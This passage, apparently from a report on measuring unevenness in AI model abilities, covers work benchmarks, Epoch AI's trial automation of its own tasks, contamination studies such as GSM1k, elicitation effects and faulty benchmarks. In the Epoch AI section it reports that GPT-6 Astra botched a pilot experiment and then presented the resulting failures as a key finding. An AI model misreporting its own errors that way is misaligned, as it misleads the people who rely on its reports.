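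GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval and passed on 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The mix of work probably explains much of the difference, since GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets and the Remote Labor Index has much more design, video and 3D modelling. The freelance projects are also longer, but length may not be the main reason. Win rates on GDPval fall steadily as tasks get longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with project length and if anything rises slightly, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

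### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI ran a smaller test in October 2026, with the advantage that the judges knew exactly what they wanted. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

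In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the work of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The same work would score zero under the Remote Labor Index's pass-or-fail rule.

The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from.

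The 65% figure excludes a basic charting task, which Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models do well, its scores will understate progress.

A newer round had the same outcome. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, even though two of them top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

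### Mollick's account of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants' study, tried Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, but that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe.

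Mollick's best example is a website about a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 researched the readings, wrote the material and built the site. Mollick checked it himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model's explanations of the poems were also confident but didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and the model then fixed it within minutes. He isn't sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

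Mollick also asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It compared 22 ideas and developed one, a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, based on public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before launch, so we don't know whether the model could have run the business.

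This is informed observation rather than measurement, because Mollick picked the tasks and judged the results himself, with no scoring rules and no older model tested on the same tasks. His account is still useful because it describes a weakness that a test with fixed answers would miss. If he is right, a profile based on such tests may look more even partly because the remaining weaknesses are now in areas the tests don't cover.

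### Do tasks with checkable answers pull ahead?

In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on those tasks more than on others. He was disputing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI is speeding up its own development, which describes abilities as advancing broadly in parallel. Neither position implies that the unevenness is narrowing. If Ord is right, the gap between checkable and other work should widen wherever models are already better at checkable work, while parallel progress would leave the gap unchanged.

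Trends in the work data offer some support for Anthropic's side. Much of reasoning models' improvement comes from rewards for checkable answers, yet o3's win rate on GDPval, where professionals judge style and presentation as well as accuracy, was nearly three times GPT-4o's. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year, on projects that are very hard to check automatically. For example, an AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. Gains clearly extend beyond tasks with an answer key, but these benchmarks don't show whether the gains on other tasks are as large, because neither compares its own checkable and uncheckable tasks over time.

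The evidence for Ord's view comes from comparing tasks at one point in time. AI did better on Epoch AI's well-defined tasks than on its open-ended ones. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. One would expect these gaps if Ord is right, but they could equally be old gaps that have stayed constant or even shrunk. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

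Models also aren't always best at the tasks that are easiest to check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 11 valuable fields but calls it bad at software engineering, where programs can test much of the work. Some early successes on the Remote Labor Index were logos and sound effects, which have no right answer, while the failures included floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. A person can check a floor plan with a ruler, but the agents of 2025 often couldn't check their own because they were poor at opening the drawing and spotting errors in it.

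## Experiments on contamination and uneven testing effort

A model's score can change without any change in its ability. Contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in the training data, raises scores. Weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt, missing tools or too little computing time, lowers them. If these influences were equally strong in every domain, they would move the whole profile up or down and leave its standard deviation alone. They distort the spread when they affect some domains more than others:

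| | Scores in four domains | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted profile | 80, 70, 50, 40 | 60 | 15.8 |
| 10 points added to all four | 90, 80, 60, 50 | 70 | 15.8 |
| 10 points added to the two strongest | 90, 80, 50, 40 | 65 | 20.6 |
| 10 points added to the two weakest | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 65 | 11.2 |
| 10 points lost in the two weakest | 80, 70, 40, 30 | 55 | 20.6 |

The same 10 points widen the profile in the third row and narrow it in the fourth. In the last row, neglecting weak domains has the same effect as inflating scores in strong ones.

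Errors in scores distort a trend only if they change from one model generation to the next. Suppose a model's true scores in four domains are 70, 60, 40 and 30, and its successor's are 80, 72, 58 and 50. The standard deviation falls from 15.8 to 11.7. If both models get 10 extra points in their two strongest domains, the standard deviation falls by the same amount, from 20.6 to 16.5. If only the successor gets the extra points, the standard deviation rises from 15.8 to 16.5, and a real narrowing looks like a slight widening (standard deviations calculated for this report).

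### A school mathematics test with new questions

GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, has been public since 2021, so any later model may have trained on it. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test designed to match GSM8K. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on people who wrote and checked the problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to write problems that took a requested number of steps to solve. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed all the checks.

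The new problems are hard to tell apart from those in GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in groups of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. A model that does worse on the new set has therefore probably benefited from something specific to GSM8K.

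This table shows how many points lower models scored on the new problems than on the old ones. A negative number means a model did better on the new ones. The averages are this report's calculations.

| Family | Models | Smallest and largest drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 and 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 and 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 and 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 and 3.5 | 2.3 |
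| Llama 2 | 3 | −1.1 and 2.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 and 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 and 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 and 0.9 | −0.8 |

Each drop has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points, so the small drops could be due to chance. OpenAI's models improved almost equally on the old and new problems. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 by 17.1 points on GSM8K and 17.9 on GSM1k (calculated here). Contamination therefore can't explain their progress in school mathematics over that period.

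The leading models may still have seen the test. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models have learned to solve such problems anyway, so having seen the old ones gives them little advantage. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to keep the test out of only its largest model's training data.

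Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A mathematics model that assigned the text a fairly low probability had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points. It may have trained on material that resembled the test without containing it.

### Equal preparation for older and newer models

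Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this subtler advantage in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer can train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions without including any from MMLU. The researchers consider this legitimate, but it makes comparisons unfair if some models have had much more of this practice than others.

The researchers tested 56 freely available base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The older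 models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

A second experiment suggests that the newer models had practised a format rather than memorised answers. HellaSwag and ARC, a test of school science, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The newer models had no advantage when tested this way. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models had a large advantage, which disappeared once older and newer models were given the same preparation. The newer models also lost their lead on MMLU itself when they no longer had to choose a letter.

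Preparation raised scores unevenly. It accounts for a lead of 19 points in mathematics but only 7 in academic knowledge, a difference of 12 points (calculated here). GPT-3 was weakest in subjects that involve calculation. For models with that weakness, extra practice in mathematics raises a low score and makes the profile look more even.

The study holds training computation constant, so it doesn't rule out that later models know more because developers trained them with more computation. Its largest models have 70 billion parameters, and it predates reasoning models. Outsiders usually can't repeat it on the leading models because it requires training them further.

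### Later checks on coding and reasoning

The clearest warning about coding tests came from OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes this to flawed tests and leaks of benchmark material into training data, and its discussion of contamination covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Coding is a strong domain for all three, so the leaks probably make their profiles look more uneven than they are.

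Epoch AI used a video game for a test closer in design to GSM1k. Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, is nearly a decade old, and models have learned a lot about it. Its sequel came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra, playing at the hardest setting, won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but human results allow a rough correction. The best players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, a rise of 1.2 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra's log-odds rose by 1.0 (calculated here). If the model had relied heavily on training text about the original game, it should have gained much less than people did.

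Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two other signs that recent models are not just repeating their training data. The models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones.

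None of this covers science questions, and outsiders can't easily fill the gap by inspecting training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't access the data needed to calculate it.

### The same model with more effort

Elicitation is easier to study, because anyone can run one model several times under different conditions. Some of the effects are larger than anything in the GSM1k results:

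| Domain | What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Agent software | Up to 11% |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | Software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning | From 62.7% to 99.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | Ten attempts instead of one, and help from GPT-5 | From 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Prompt and sampling settings | Between 74% and 80% |

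The coding and science results come from an analysis by Epoch AI, which The Decoder summarised. Agent software is the program that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees at each step. Changing it made more than three times as much difference on the puzzle games as on coding. The comparison is loose because the models were different and the agent software compared on coding was presumably already quite good in both cases.

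It would be more useful to know how much each domain gains from the same additional effort. We can measure effort by the number of attempts, since a change of software has no natural unit. Going from one attempt to ten is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added at most 2 points on OSWorld (calculated here). We would need the same figure for coding to say which domain benefits more.

Testing effort can also be measured in computing time. According to Epoch AI, experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, meaning that each doubling of computing time adds about the same amount. The gains may last longer in domains where answers are easy to check. Suppose each doubling adds 3 points in coding and 1 point in a visual domain. After four doublings, or 16 times as much computing time, coding gains 12 points and the visual domain gains 4, so the gap changes by 8 points. Neither budget is the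 correct one, so a profile of the model's abilities is incomplete without the budget used.

More effort doesn't improve results on every task. When Epoch AI had models play the same long board game repeatedly, the models improved little or not at all.

A careless setup can also make a model look much worse than it is. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, while Anthropic had reported 65% on the same questions. This difference is as large as the 10-point one in the made-up profile above. Epoch AI attributes the difference between its score and Anthropic's to different settings but can't identify which ones, since developers often don't publish them.

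### Why coding gets the most effort

Checkable answers make code well suited to reinforcement learning. They also let developers try many prompts and tools with little effort and keep the ones that work.

Coding is also profitable. Epoch AI suggests that developers with limited resources may concentrate on a few central domains such as coding and neglect many other economically valuable ones. The companies also use their own products, and Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

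As a result, a coding score often measures what a model can do with carefully built software, while a clock-reading score measures how it answers a plain question. Readers often can't tell how much help a model had. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 when published coding results put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts that this was the real order and complains that such results come with very little information about the software, prompts and tools used.

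### Faults in the tests

Faulty tests distort a model's ability profile even when the testing is fair. In October 2026, Epoch AI began to publish reviews of other organisations' benchmarks as well as its own. Of the eight benchmarks in the batch that Mantell and Stewart announced later that month, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and it lacked the information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common serious faults are, and Epoch AI did not pick them at random.

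As with MMLU's answer keys, faults distort the spread when some domains have more of them than others, and two recent audits suggest that this can happen on a large scale:

- OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark less than five months earlier as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified.
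- Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections to its own mathematics benchmark raised the scores but left the ranking of models much the same.

A stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but if every model gains points only in mathematics, the spread of each model's scores across abilities can change while the ranking stays the same.

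Broken tasks can also make a model's abilities look much more uneven than they are. Suppose a model would score 90% in each of four domains, one of which is coding. If 30% of the coding tasks are impossible to pass, its coding score drops to 63%, and the standard deviation across the four domains rises from 0 to 11.7 points (calculated here). That is more than GPT-4o's standard deviation of 7.6 points across 23 MMLU subjects.

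Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*. They questioned whether the tests support the claims that people base on them, which is a broader issue than wrong answer keys.

Flawed benchmark questions are getting easier to find. Stanford's *fantastic bugs* presents a method that flags questions with unusual patterns in models' answers, then has a language model review them before a human expert does. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it ranked as most suspicious were flawed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the study of equal preparation, considers benchmarks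 fundamentally broken but fixable.

### A fair protocol

These experiments suggest how researchers could measure the trend in spread properly. They would need to meet four conditions.

**New parallel questions.** Each domain needs new questions that match an established test in difficulty, and researchers should keep them private until every model has taken them. Researchers can check the match with the methods used for GSM1k. People should be unable to tell the two sets apart and should solve them equally often. Models older than the original test should also solve them equally often. At GSM1k's price, ten domains would cost about $1.8 million (calculated here), and more if specialists have to write the questions. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so it can't serve as an unseen test for today's models.

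Every model should get the same computing time and software in every domain. But any single amount of computing time favours the domains where it helps most, so the researchers should repeat the tests with several amounts and report the spread in scores across domains for each. Where they can train the models further, they should also give them equal training before the tests.

**One model version throughout.** A profile should not combine a coding score from one version or effort setting with a vision score from another.

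Published scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from the prompts and software of their time. Comparing these models with newer ones would require running them on the new tests under the new conditions, which is possible only if their developers still make them available.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. This approach would suit any domain, and the difference between a model's two scores would give a rough estimate of the distortion in each one.

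### How close the published comparisons come

No published profile meets all four conditions. GSM1k comes closest: it has new questions, uses one prompt for all models and includes results for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but it covers only one domain. The study of equal preparation controls for practice better than any other, but it uses old questions and tests none of OpenAI's models.

Among comparisons that span several domains, the benchmarks Epoch AI runs itself are the best controlled. Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings, repeats most tests several times, identifies the exact version of each model and includes GPT-4. But its tests cover mostly mathematics, science and coding, and the questions are largely public, apart from those in FrontierMath. The scores it collects from elsewhere, which are part of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, are less comparable. Ho and colleagues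 acknowledge that the tests behind these scores generally don't use the same agent software for different models.

Japan's university entrance exams have new questions every January, so models can't have memorised them in advance. But the exams vary in difficulty from year to year, and nobody has published results for the older models on the 2026 papers. The ten-domain battery uses the same tasks for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which removes one source of error from its trend. The MMLU comparison from GPT-3 to GPT-4o meets hardly any of the conditions, because it uses old public questions and scores from three teams.

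### Do the distortions exaggerate or hide narrowing?

Training on exam questions probably affected measured unevenness differently before and after reasoning models appeared. GPT-3 had little or no training specifically in answering exam questions, while its successors had a great deal. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such training helps most where a model would otherwise be guessing. Part of the improvement in GPT-3's weakest subjects may therefore come from training on the question format, which would exaggerate any narrowing between 2020 and 2024.

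Since then, developers have put most of their effort into coding and mathematics, which are now among the models' strengths. Extra points in these areas, including those from leaked coding tasks, widen the measured spread, so a profile from 2025 or 2026 may hide some real narrowing.

Two things have the opposite effect and make profiles look more even. Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro hold down scores in a strong domain. Developers also have a reason to prepare for a test of some weakness once it becomes well known. A model that improves on ClockBench because its developer bought thousands of pictures of clocks has gained a real skill, but its score would be weak evidence of its ability on other visual tasks.

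Elicitation is probably a larger problem than contamination for the leading models. In the GSM1k comparison, contamination made almost no difference to their scores, whereas changing the software or settings moved scores by 10 points in science and 37 in puzzle games. Most of the changes in standard deviation between generations reported in earlier sections are smaller than these shifts. An experimenter could find out how much of the reported change is real by testing two generations of one company's models in every domain, first with plain prompts and then with the best available software.
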